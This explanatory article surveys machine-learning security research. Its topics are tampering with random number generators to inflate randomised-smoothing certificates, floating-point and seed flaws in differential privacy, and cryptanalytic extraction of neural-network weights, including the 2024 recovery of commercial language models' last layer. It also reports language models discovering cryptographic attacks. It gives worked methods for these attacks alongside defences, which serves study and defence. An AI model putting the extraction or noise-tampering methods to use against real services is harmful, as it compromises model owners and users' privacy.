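The second approach was to alter a few bits inside PCG64. NumPy makes each normally distributed number from 64 random bits: 8 determine the slice of the bell curve, 1 the sign, and 55 the position within the slice. One attack changed sign bits to turn negative noise positive. Positive noise only makes pixels brighter, so the copies don't show how the classifier responds to darker pixels. Another attack changed the slice bits to move the noise closer to zero, which made the copies too similar to the original. Both attacks can make the classifier's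 answers agree more often than they should, so the formula gives too large a radius.

| Attack | Images with a radius at least 1.5 times too large | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| All noise positive | 28% | 81 times |
| Some negative noise made positive, mildest setting | 9% | 18 times |
| Noise closer to zero, strongest setting | 26% | 41 times |
| Noise closer to zero, mildest setting | 7% | 6 times |

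Such errors matter because an attacker can look for adversarial examples in the area wrongly certified as safe. Earlier tests on a large image collection found adversarial examples for 17 percent of images when searching up to 1.5 times the true radius, and for 53 percent at twice the radius.

The 81-fold error is less dramatic than it sounds because the image had almost no certified protection to begin with. With the σ = 0.25 used in the experiments, the software can certify a radius of at most about 0.8, even if all 10,000 copies get the same answer. For an 81-fold error, the true radius must therefore have been about 0.01 or less.

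The largest errors were the easiest to detect. Dahiya and colleagues ran the 15 statistical tests for random number generators published by NIST, the US standards agency, on sequences of a million bits. The version with the 81-fold error failed 10 of them, and even the mildest attacks failed several. The three tests that worked best against the mild attacks have a recommended minimum of only 100 bits, but those attacks mostly passed until the sequences were longer than 100,000 bits. A separate test of 5,000 finished noise values detected every version in the table except the one with a maximum error of 6-fold.

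Statistical tests can detect certain suspicious patterns in a random number generator's output, but they can't show that the generator is secure. Dahiya and colleagues say that NIST certified PCG64 as cryptographically secure, whereas Prabhu and colleagues classify it as insecure. PCG64 passes the tests, but its designers didn't build it to resist prediction.

Controlling a victim's random number generator is hard, but there is a precedent. In the 2000s, the NSA promoted Dual EC, a generator that researchers suspected had a backdoor, and the security company RSA made it the default in one of its libraries. Documents leaked in 2013 described an NSA programme to weaken encryption standards.

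Switching to a secure generator doesn't fully solve the problem, because an attacker can tamper with the later step that converts its bits into normally distributed numbers. Users also need to check that nobody has altered the library, for example by verifying its signature with Sigstore.

### What a correct certificate leaves open

Even with perfect noise, a certificate shows only that the answer stays the same within the radius, and that answer may be wrong. For example, a classifier that labels every image "cat" would receive a large certified radius for a picture of a dog.

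Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that adversarial examples can have certificates too. Suppose an attacker changes a picture of a stop sign until the classifier classifies it as a speed limit sign with high confidence. If the user receives only the altered picture, the software can certify the wrong answer, and the certified radius then measures how far the altered picture is from being classified differently.

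The radius also applies to only one way of measuring change. Rotating a picture by a few degrees can greatly change many pixels, so the result may lie far outside the radius even though a person sees the same object. An attacker who can read the certificates learns where not to search, which makes adversarial examples easier to find. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, and warn that calling them guarantees can encourage people to neglect other defences.

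*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certification because it ends the cycle in which researchers propose a defence and others soon break it. A valid certificate rules out every attack within the radius, including ones nobody has invented yet. But this helps only if the original input was trustworthy and the attacker is limited to changes the certificate covers.

### Differential privacy

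Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients have a certain disease. If the count is 100 without Alice's record and 101 with it, someone who knows all the other patients' diagnoses can tell whether Alice has the disease. The hospital can hide this by adding random noise to the count before publishing it.

Differential privacy makes the protection precise. Take any two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

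Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, including one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so someone who sees the result learns little about whether that person's record was included. With ε = 8, the factor is nearly 3,000. The *FAQ* for Opacus, a PyTorch library for private training, recommends a δ smaller than one divided by the number of training examples.

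To train a neural network privately, developers usually add noise to the gradients. Each training step works as follows:

1. The software picks a random batch of examples.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each example.
3. It shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, so that no example has too much influence. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
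4. It adds up the gradients and adds random noise from a bell curve to every number in the total.
5. It uses the noisy total to update the weights.

More noise gives a smaller ε but a less accurate model. In *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy*, Kalinin and Pagh (2026) trained a small image classifier that was 56 percent accurate with ε = 8 and 44 percent with ε = 0.5.

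### Predictable noise

An attacker who can predict the noise can subtract it. Prabhu and colleagues describe how this could happen in TensorFlow Federated, a library that lets many participants train a shared model without sending their data to the server. The server adds noise to the combined updates using a seed taken from its clock. The clock counts in microseconds, so a malicious participant who knows to within 10 seconds when the server started has only about 10 million (2^23) seeds to try, compared with 2^128 keys for AES-128. With the right seed, the participant can remove the noise from every round and use known methods to reconstruct other participants' data from the updates.

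Testing the noise doesn't reveal this flaw, because predictable noise can still have the right distribution. Prabhu and colleagues ran DeltaSiege, a tool that looks for violations of differential privacy, on Opacus with secure and ordinary random number generators. It reported roughly the same number of violations for both.

Even a secure generator slightly weakens the guarantee of differential privacy, which by definition covers attackers with unlimited computing power. Such attackers could try every possible seed. *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020), about the US census, explains that with a secure generator the guarantee covers only attackers with realistic computing power, as is the case for most encryption.

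### Rounding errors that reveal the data

Unpredictable noise can also fail if a computer can't produce all the values the mathematics requires. Mironov (2012) gives a simple example in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*. If the hospital's noise is always an even number, however large, a published figure of 94 means the true number is even, so it must be 100 and not 101.

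Real software has a subtler version of this problem. Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which have limited precision and are unevenly spaced. For example, there are as many between 0.25 and 0.5 as between 0.5 and 1. When software calculates noise with a logarithm and rounds the result, some values appear too often and others never do. Adding the noise to 100 and to 101 can therefore produce different sets of possible results.

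Mironov compared true answers of 0 and 1. The result 1.5 + 2 × 2^−52 was possible only if the true answer was 1, and 1.5 + 3 × 2^−52 only if it was 0. Someone who saw either result would know the true answer, although differential privacy requires that both answers remain possible. All four general-purpose privacy systems available at the time had this flaw.

Mironov's attack applied to Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak than a bell curve. *Are We There Yet?* (2021) extended such attacks to the bell-curve noise used in private training. It also examined the main proposed remedy, using only whole-number noise. This closes the gaps, but the time the software takes to generate the noise can reveal its size. In 2022, Haney, Desfontaines and colleagues found another kind of rounding flaw in several open-source libraries (*Precision-based attacks and interval refining*).

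### Secure modes and their cost

Opacus has an optional secure mode that addresses both problems. It gets random bits from torchcsprng, an add-on that runs AES in counter mode. To make rounding attacks harder, secure mode combines four random draws into each noise value, according to NHS England's *Opacus' secure mode*.

How much a secure generator slows training depends on the model and the batch size. In Kalinin and Pagh's tests, the secure mode increased training time by about 6 percent for the small image classifier and 22 percent for BERT, a language model with about 100 million weights. They cite earlier tests in which secure generators slowed training by 74 to more than 400 percent. Those tests used batches of only 32 examples, so generating noise took up a larger share of the training time.

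Compatibility is another obstacle. Prabhu and colleagues found that torchcsprng had received no updates since 2021 and no longer worked with current versions of PyTorch and Opacus without manual changes. IBM's Diffprivlib library also offers secure noise, but TensorFlow Privacy and JAX Privacy did not when the team examined them.

Kalinin and Pagh also caution that Opacus's protection against rounding attacks has no formal proof. Their own method rounds each noisy value to a randomly shifted grid of evenly spaced points. Rounding a value that is already private can't reveal anything more about the data, so the original privacy proof still applies. The software picks the grid point directly, without first calculating the unrounded noise, so it needs only about two random bytes per weight. The method added 3 to 7 percent to training time, but it doesn't prevent timing attacks.

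### When an ordinary generator is good enough

An ordinary random number generator is fine for choosing a network's initial weights and for dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (2018) explains that only randomness counted in the privacy calculation has to come from a secure generator. This always includes the noise, and it includes the choice of batches if the developer claims extra privacy because an attacker doesn't know which examples were in each batch. According to *Cryptographically Secure RNG in Opacus*, a developer who picks batches with an ordinary generator still has differential privacy but can't claim that extra protection.

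Randomised smoothing mainly needs noise with the right distribution, which an ordinary random number generator can provide if nobody has tampered with it. A fixed public seed is still risky, because an attacker who knows the noise in advance could design an input to exploit it.

Encryption keys and random nonces always need a secure generator. The final version of a privately trained model needs one too, but Opacus's developers suggest using the faster generator for experiments, then turning on the secure mode and retraining from scratch. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) adds that developers should never save a secure generator's seed or write it into the code, and that generators running in parallel need different seeds. If two computers shared a seed, they could add identical noise, and an attacker could cancel it by subtracting one result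 from the other, much as XORing two ciphertexts cancels a reused keystream.

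## Recovering a neural network's weights from its answers

Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it. A thief who can't reach a company's weight files can still query its model as an ordinary customer. Every answer depends on the weights, so well-chosen queries can reveal them. Since 2020, cryptographers have adapted codebreaking methods to attack neural networks, and they can now reconstruct small networks almost exactly. In 2026, one team did so using only the predicted labels.

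### How a network resembles a cipher

In his 1991 paper *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, called machine learning and cryptanalysis sister fields because both involve trying to work out an unknown function from examples of its inputs and outputs.

Block ciphers and neural networks also have similar structures, as *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) explains. A block cipher such as AES repeats a linear step and a nonlinear step many times. The nonlinear step uses a fixed table, the S-box, to replace each byte with another. A typical simple neural network also alternates linear and nonlinear steps. Its nonlinear step is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network's weights and biases (constants added in each layer) correspond to the cipher's secret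 key. An attacker who can choose a network's inputs and see its outputs is in much the same position as one carrying out a chosen-plaintext attack on a cipher.

AES and ReLU networks react very differently to small input changes. Changing one bit of an AES input changes about half the output bits in a way nobody can predict. A small enough change to a ReLU network's input changes the output in exact proportion. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, point out that cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand chosen-plaintext attacks. It would be surprising if neural networks, which nobody designed for that purpose, withstood them by accident. But a model thief has a harder goal than someone attacking a cipher. Cryptographers consider a cipher broken if an attacker can tell its output from random data, while the thief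 needs to recover the weights.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis in 1990. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a fixed way and compares the ciphertexts. XORing both messages with the same key leaves their difference unchanged, just as a reused keystream cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference that enters the first S-box without knowing the key. The difference that comes out depends on the actual values, and therefore on the key. If some output differences are much more common than others, the attacker can try every value of a few key bits and keep the one that best fits the observed pairs. Model extraction also compares the outputs for nearby inputs, but looks for places where the differences suddenly change.

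### Recovering a network with two neurons

Suppose a service computes

f(x1, x2) = 2·ReLU(x1 − 2x2 + 1) − ReLU(3x1 + x2)

The attacker knows that the network has two inputs and one layer of ReLU neurons, but none of the numbers. He keeps x2 at 0 and varies x1:

| x1 | −2 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

The graph has three straight pieces, with slopes of 0, 2 and −1, which meet at x1 = −1 and x1 = 0. A ReLU neuron bends the graph only where the number entering it passes through zero. Each corner, called a critical point, is therefore where a neuron switches on or off.

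Next, he measures how f responds to each input on each piece. He picks a point on the piece, adds 0.1 to x1, then adds 0.1 to x2 instead, and divides each change in f by 0.1. The two results together are the gradient.

| Starting point | f | f with x1 + 0.1 | f with x2 + 0.1 | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.5, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (−0.5, 0) | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | (2, −4) |
| (0.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | (−1, −5) |

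At the first corner, the gradient changes by (2, −4). Only one neuron switches there, so the whole change comes from that neuron, and its weights must be in the ratio 1 to −2. At the second corner, the gradient changes by (−3, −1), so the other neuron's weights are in the ratio 3 to 1.

The corners also give the biases. With weights of 1 and −2, the first neuron's input at (−1, 0) is −1 plus the bias. This has to be zero, so the bias is 1. The same calculation gives the second neuron a bias of 0.

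The attacker can't tell whether the first term is 2·ReLU(x1 − 2x2 + 1) or ReLU(2x1 − 4x2 + 2), but this doesn't matter because the two are equal for every input. He does need to know which side of its corner each neuron is active on. The first jump would look the same if the neuron had weights of −1 and 2 and a bias of −1, and switched off at the corner instead of on.

Two neurons allow four combinations of signs, which would give gradients of (0, 0), (−2, 4), (3, 1) and (1, 5) to the left of both corners. He measured (0, 0) there, so both neurons are off on the left, and he has recovered the whole function.

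### Peeling off one layer at a time

Larger networks need the same steps, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, describe:

1. The attacker queries the network along lines through the input space and narrows down the places where the slope changes.
2. At each critical point, he measures the jump in the gradient. This gives him a neuron's signature, meaning its weights and bias up to an unknown common factor.
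3. He groups the critical points that belong to the same neuron and combines their measurements.
4. He works out each neuron's sign.
5. He now knows the first layer and can calculate its output for any query. He treats that output as the input to the second layer and starts again.
6. The last layer has no ReLU, so he recovers it by solving linear equations.

A first-layer neuron switches along a flat surface that runs through the whole input space. In the example, these surfaces are the lines x1 − 2x2 + 1 = 0 and 3x1 + x2 = 0. A deeper neuron's surface bends wherever an earlier neuron switches. It is flat only in the space of inputs to its own layer, so the attacker has to recover the layers in order.

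Deeper layers are harder to recover. If a neuron in the previous layer is inactive, it outputs zero, so the attacker learns nothing about the weight attached to it and has to find other critical points where that neuron is active. Errors in the early layers also carry over into the later ones.

### When the service returns scores

A classifier usually computes a score for each class and picks the highest-scoring one. Attackers who can see the exact scores need relatively few queries. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered a 100,000-parameter network trained to read handwritten digits in less than an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2^−25, or about 0.00000003.

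However, their way of finding the signs could take exponential time. A layer of 256 neurons has 2^256 combinations of signs, as many as there are 256-bit keys. At the Eurocrypt conference in 2024, Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, including Shamir, presented a method that takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

"Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models" finds the sign of a neuron's weights, which determines when the neuron is active, by changing the number entering it slightly in each direction. ReLU passes the change to later layers on the active side and blocks it on the inactive side, so the direction that changes the final scores more is probably the active one. The paper tests the method on an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each and about 1.2 million parameters.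 Finding the signs took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer.

That figure covers only one step of the attack. At Eurocrypt 2026, another team combined all the steps and extracted trained networks with many layers.

### When the service returns only labels

Many services hide the scores and return only a label such as "cat" or "dog". With this hard-label access, the attacker can't measure a gradient directly but can find the boundary where one label changes to another.

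Suppose the service in the example returns "low" if f is below 0.5, "medium" if it is between 0.5 and 1, and "high" if it is above 1. The attacker takes one low input and one medium input and repeatedly tests the point halfway between them until he reaches the boundary. He then follows the boundary, which is straight until a neuron switches and makes it bend.

The low-medium boundary bends at about (−0.107, 0.321) and the medium-high boundary at about (−0.071, 0.214). Both points lie on the line 3x1 + x2 = 0, which gives him the second neuron's weights up to scale. He learns nothing about where the first neuron switches, because f is never positive there and neither boundary reaches it.

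Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented a polynomial-time version of this attack at Eurocrypt 2025. They applied it to an image classifier with 832 hidden neurons and nearly a million parameters. But their software read some information from inside the network that a real attacker wouldn't have, such as exact gradients. They also didn't count the time needed to group the points, which they expected to take weeks if done naively.

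*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a faster way to group the points. The earlier method did a large matrix calculation for each pair of points. The new one calculates an approximate signature for each point once, then checks whether two signatures have nearly the same direction. Grouping 2,000 points this way took about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the earlier method.

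### Is the attack really polynomial?

In October 2025, Ito and colleagues challenged an assumption behind the polynomial-time claim. The attack depends on observing each neuron switching, but some neurons in trained networks are almost always active. ReLU makes every input to a deeper layer zero or positive, so a neuron there with mostly positive weights may never switch off. The number of queries it can take to observe such a neuron switching grows exponentially with the layer's depth.

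An attacker can ignore neurons that are always off, since they contribute nothing to the output, but leaving out a neuron that is always on ruins the rest of the extraction because it affects every later layer.

Ito and colleagues also found a way around the problem. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so a neuron that is always active is a linear step before the next layer. The attacker can recover its effect from the points where neurons in the next layer switch on or off. The copy gives the right answers as long as the neuron stays active. The original polynomial-time claim is therefore too broad, but these neurons don't offer reliable protection.

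### Trained networks recovered from labels alone

The same three researchers published a complete attack in September 2026 in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026). They extracted four trained networks using only their output labels. Each network had 784 inputs, 16 neurons per hidden layer and 10 possible labels. Two classified handwritten digits (MNIST) and two pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

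| Training data | Hidden layers | Queries | Labels that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.7% |

Their main advance was a way to find the signs without extra queries, by reusing the directions of the label boundary on either side of each bend. The 2025 method had to move along the boundary in both directions, at 100 to 1,000 points for each neuron, and measure how far it could go before a later neuron switched.

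The idea also works in the two-neuron example. At each bend, the boundary is perpendicular to the gradient, which is (2, −4) where the second neuron is off and (−1, −5) where it is on. The second gradient includes a contribution from the neuron's weights, (3, 1), so it should align more closely with them. On a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (parallel), the alignment is 0.14 when the neuron is off and 0.50 when it is on.

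In a real network, the comparison at a single bend can be misleading, so the attacker combines comparisons from many bends. With 50 bends per neuron, Ito and colleagues correctly recovered 506 of 510 signs in a larger test network. The older method recovered 337 using the same bends.

The matching percentages come from random inputs that look like static, not from pictures of digits or clothes. The recovered weights were accurate to about 0.00001, so the copies should also do well on real pictures. But the attack skipped neurons that were active for at most 1 percent of the random inputs, and some of these neurons could be active more often on real pictures.

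The number of queries is a bigger obstacle. On the smaller networks, which have about 13,500 parameters, the attack used about 390,000 queries per parameter, compared with about 30 in the 2020 attack that used scores. At 1,000 queries a second, the attack would take two months for the smaller networks and more than three years for the larger ones.

### Convolutional networks

Most of these attacks target fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Image classifiers often use convolutional layers instead. These layers apply the same small grid of weights, called the kernel, at every position in the image.

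The repetition helps the attacker because critical points at different positions reveal the same few weights. Chen and colleagues used this repetition to recover the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small classic network, from labels alone. The attack took about 13 hours and 2.1 billion queries. It was the first hard-label attack on networks with max pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small area.

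Earlier attacks required knowing the network's design. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement for convolutional networks. Each recovered signature has nonzero weights only where the kernel touches the image, so the pattern of zeros shows the kernel's size and how far it moves at each step. Comparing the nonzero weights reveals other settings. The team recovered the exact design of every network it tested, with only a few additional queries.

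### Transformers

Language models use the transformer design, and many replace ReLU with smooth functions, which have no corners. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) instead measured curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. In small image classifiers, 8,193 queries revealed the approximate direction of most neurons' weights in a layer. They then trained the remaining parameters on further queries. With the copied layer in place, the classifier gave the same answer as the original more than 92 percent of the time.

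Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) went further in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* and recovered a complete transformer block, one of the units that a language model stacks dozens of times. The largest block they recovered had about a million parameters. The attack needed fewer than one query for every two parameters, because each answer contained 256 numbers. Even when the block used 16-bit numbers, the copy's outputs were off by less than 1 percent.

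Both attacks require the attacker to send chosen lists of numbers directly into a layer or block and read the numbers that come out, which a normal chatbot doesn't allow. Hasan and Vassilev note that this could happen if a company splits a model across several machines and lets outsiders call one part directly. Zheng and colleagues used synthetic blocks, not parts of a trained language model. They cite another team that recovered small models with several layers in November 2026, but that team used 128-bit arithmetic and could read the final internal values for every token.

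### The last layer of a commercial language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used a much simpler method to recover the last layer of two commercial OpenAI language models, ada and babbage, for less than $20.

The last layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but the internal list in these models has only one or two thousand numbers, so the scores can't vary independently.

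For a small example, suppose there are three tokens and only two internal numbers. The first token's score equals the first number, the second token's score equals the second number, and the third token's score is their sum. Three prompts might produce these scores:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Prompt B | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Prompt C | 5 | −2 | 3 |

The third column is always the sum of the first two. Someone who sees only the scores can therefore tell that there are two internal numbers, and that the third token's weights are the sum of the other two tokens' weights.

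The real attack works the same way:

1. The attacker sends more prompts than the internal list has numbers and collects the scores for the whole vocabulary each time.
2. He puts the scores in a table and uses a standard linear algebra method to count how many rows are independent. This gives the length of the internal list.
3. The same calculation gives him the last layer's weights, except that he can't tell which combination of the internal numbers the model actually uses.

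OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. Log-probabilities are the tokens' scores with the same amount subtracted from each. But the service let users add a bias to any token's score. The researchers added a large bias to a few tokens at a time, which pushed them to the top of the list, and then subtracted the bias from the results.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports that the hidden dimension, the length of the vector passed to the last layer, is 1,024 in OpenAI's ada and 2,048 in babbage. The paper also describes recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension and estimates that extracting that model's last layer would cost less than $2,000. The method can't continue into the earlier layers, which contain nonlinear steps and perform most of the model's computation.

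OpenAI and Google both changed their services in response. OpenAI stopped letting users use the bias to bring other tokens into the list of returned log-probabilities. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) describes services as typically returning log-probabilities for only the top 5 or 20 tokens. The hidden tokens make up most of the vocabulary but may account for little of the probability. If the top five tokens have a combined probability of 99 percent, someone copying the model's predictions is uncertain only about how the last 1 percent is divided among the rest.

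### What this means for large models

The attacks that recover whole networks depend on conditions that commercial language models mostly don't meet:

| | Attacks on small networks | Commercial language model |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Usually known | Often secret |
| Inputs | Any numbers | Tokens from a fixed list |
| Outputs | Exact scores or labels | Text, sometimes a few log-probabilities |
| Number format | High precision | Often 16 bits or fewer |
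| Parameters | Thousands to about a million | Billions |

Keeping a network's design secret offers the least protection. Liu and colleagues recovered the design of convolutional networks along with their weights, and the attack on OpenAI's models revealed a number that the company had kept secret.

Low precision is a more serious problem for the attacker, because rounding can hide the tiny output changes he needs to measure. The results of Zheng and colleagues suggest he can overcome this, at least for a single block.

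The limit on inputs is harder to get around. The attacker in the two-neuron example could add 0.1 to x1 and see how the output changed. A chatbot user can replace one word with another, but can't change a word by a small amount. Replacing a word changes the input so much that thousands of neurons may switch at once, so the attacker can't tell which one caused the change in the output.

Model size is another obstacle. If a 7-billion-parameter model needed 30 queries per parameter, as the 2020 attack did with exact scores, extracting it would take about 210 billion queries. The true number could be much higher, since errors build up over many layers. Theoretical work hasn't yet solved this problem either. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) analyses how to recover part of a transformer, but describes its setting as simplified and without immediate implications.

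No published attack comes close to recovering all the weights of a large language model through a normal chatbot. Small classifiers that return exact scores are at more immediate risk, particularly if they accept any input and don't limit queries.

### Copying behaviour by distillation

An attacker can make a useful copy of a model without its original weights. In distillation, he collects the model's answers to many questions and trains his own model to give similar ones. He doesn't have to know the model's design or measure tiny differences in its answers, and his queries can look like any other customer's. Distillation is therefore a more realistic way to copy a large language model than recovering its weights.

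The copy is reliable only on inputs like those it was trained on. Suppose someone queries the two-neuron network only at x2 = 0, with x1 between −0.9 and −0.1. All the answers fit the line 2x1 + 2, and a student model that learns this line will match the original on that range. At x1 = 2, it will answer 6, while the original answers 0. An attacker who has recovered the weights has an exact copy, which gives the right answer everywhere and which he can study offline to find inputs that fool the original.

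Two models with different weights can give the same answers, so high agreement doesn't prove that an attacker has recovered the weights. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) recovered some neurons by cryptanalysis, then trained the rest of the copy on the original model's labels. When they stopped using the original's weights to find the neurons' signs, they got more signs wrong, but the finished copy still agreed closely with the original.

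For networks trained on small colour photographs, the copies gave the same label as the original only 56 to 58 percent of the time, though this was better than distillation alone in the same experiment. The cryptanalytic part used gradients and other information from inside the original, so the result doesn't show what an outsider could do.

### Defences and their limits

The simplest defence is to return less information. If a service returns only labels, the attacker needs far more queries, as the jump from about 30 to 390,000 per parameter suggests. But some customers need the confidence scores, for example to send uncertain cases to a human.

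Rounding the scores is a compromise. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that rounding severely weakened some attacks on simple models and had no effect on others. It can also fail if the attacker takes larger steps. Suppose the service in the example rounds f to a whole number. Near (−0.5, 0), the values 1, 1.2 and 0.6 all become 1, so steps of 0.1 show no change. But f is exactly 0 at (−1, 0) and exactly 2 at (0, 0), so a step between these corners still gives the correct slope of 2.

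Wu and colleagues cite an attack that gets past rounding in this way. Hasan and Vassilev similarly found that rounding and random noise each worked well against their original attack, but much less well after they adjusted the step size.

Another defence, TraintoDefend, pushes neurons towards similar weights during training, so that they switch at nearly the same time and the attacker can't separate them. Its inventors reported in 2025 that existing attacks did not succeed within 48 hours.

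Wu and colleagues broke the defense in November 2026. They found that similar neurons often still switch separately. The older attack failed because it assigned two measurements to the same neuron if enough of their weights matched, even when the others were clearly different. The new attack compares all the weights and the bias together. On six protected networks, it raised the share of first-layer signatures recovered from 0 to 100 percent.

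Developers can also limit how many queries each customer makes. This works well against attacks that need billions of queries, although an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes a variant in which the user's computer has to solve a puzzle before it gets an answer. If each puzzle took a tenth of a second, 100 queries would require 10 seconds of computing time, while an attack using 5.3 billion queries would require almost 17 years.

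Query limits are less useful against distillation, which can succeed with far fewer queries. A developer can add a watermark, a hidden pattern in the model's answers that a copy may learn. The watermark may help the developer prove copying later, but it doesn't prevent it.

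## AI attacks on cryptographic algorithms in 2026

AI developers have begun using language models to attack cryptography. In July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had developed with little human help. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other sped up an attack on a shortened version of AES. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), developing each attack cost roughly $100,000 in model usage.

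Neither attack threatens a system in use. But in December, the US government announced that AI companies had also found weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on every day.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a candidate in a NIST competition for signature schemes that resist quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Its security depends on the lattice isomorphism problem, which is to work out how to turn one description of a lattice into a different description of the same lattice.

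The attack uses a symmetry of the lattice, a movement that puts every point where another point was. For example, turning a sheet of squared paper by 90 degrees maps the corners of the squares onto one another. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one. Several copies of Mythos working together found one. The first copy to look at the key idea rejected it as infeasible, but a second made it work.

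Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours. For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the attack cut the expected number of operations needed to recover the private key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. A computer can carry out 2^38 operations (about 275 billion) within hours.

Larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to attack because the computation required grows exponentially with the key size. Doubling the key size would restore the original security level but remove much of HAWK's appeal over its competitors. Nobody has to replace any software, since HAWK was only a candidate. The attack doesn't apply to other lattice schemes.

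### Attacking seven rounds of AES

Cryptographers call each repetition of AES's scrambling steps a round. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, has 10. Cryptanalysts often study versions with fewer rounds to see how much of a safety margin the full cipher has. The margin can disappear quickly as rounds are taken away, as the costs listed by Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026), in *CryptanalysisBench*, show:

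| Rounds | Approximate cost of the best known attack |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2^16 |
| 6 | 2^40 |
| 7 | 2^100 |

A laptop can do 2^16 operations in a fraction of a second, but no computer could finish 2^100. Against all 10 rounds, the best known attack is still essentially to try every key.

Mythos improved a meet-in-the-middle attack on seven rounds. The basic idea is easiest to see with a message that someone has encrypted twice, using two different 20-bit keys. Trying every pair of keys would take 2^40 attempts, about a trillion. An attacker who knows one plaintext and its ciphertext can do much better:

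1. He encrypts the plaintext with each of the 2^20 possible first keys and stores the results in a table.
2. He decrypts the ciphertext with each of the 2^20 possible second keys and looks up each result in the table.
3. A match in the middle gives him a likely pair of keys, which he tests on another message.

This takes about two million operations instead of a trillion, but the attacker needs enough memory for the table.

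Attacks on AES are more complicated, because all the round keys come from one main key and the attacker can't split the cipher neatly in two. The attacker builds a table of patterns that the middle rounds can produce, then guesses parts of the key in the outer rounds and checks whether the result matches a pattern. At one stage of the earlier attack, the attacker had to try 256 values and look up each one.

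Mythos removed that step by finding a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 values. As a simpler example, suppose an unknown number has been added to every entry in the list 5, 9, 2. If the number is 3, the list becomes 8, 12, 5. The differences between neighbouring entries are 4 and −7 in both lists, so an attacker who stores the differences doesn't have to guess the number. The real fingerprint, which the model named the Möbius Bridge, takes longer to compute. Together with other improvements, it makes the attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best of its type.

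The attack requires 2^105 chosen plaintexts. Even if the key's owner encrypted a trillion blocks a second for the attacker, producing them would take more than a trillion years. Neither this attack nor an older seven-round attack listed by Fluri and colleagues works on the full cipher. The older one needs 1/256 as many plaintexts, so the new one isn't better in every respect.

### Finding an attack takes less time than checking it

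In the first AES runs, the model stopped early and reported finding nothing easy. An Anthropic researcher told it to look for new ideas, then sent three more short messages over the next three days, mostly urging it not to settle for easier targets. The model produced about a billion tokens in total.

The model developed the AES attack in about a week. Two researchers, who weren't experts in cryptography, then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Nobody can run an attack that needs 2^105 plaintexts, so they had to check the reasoning. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify, because they could run the code and see whether it recovered a key.

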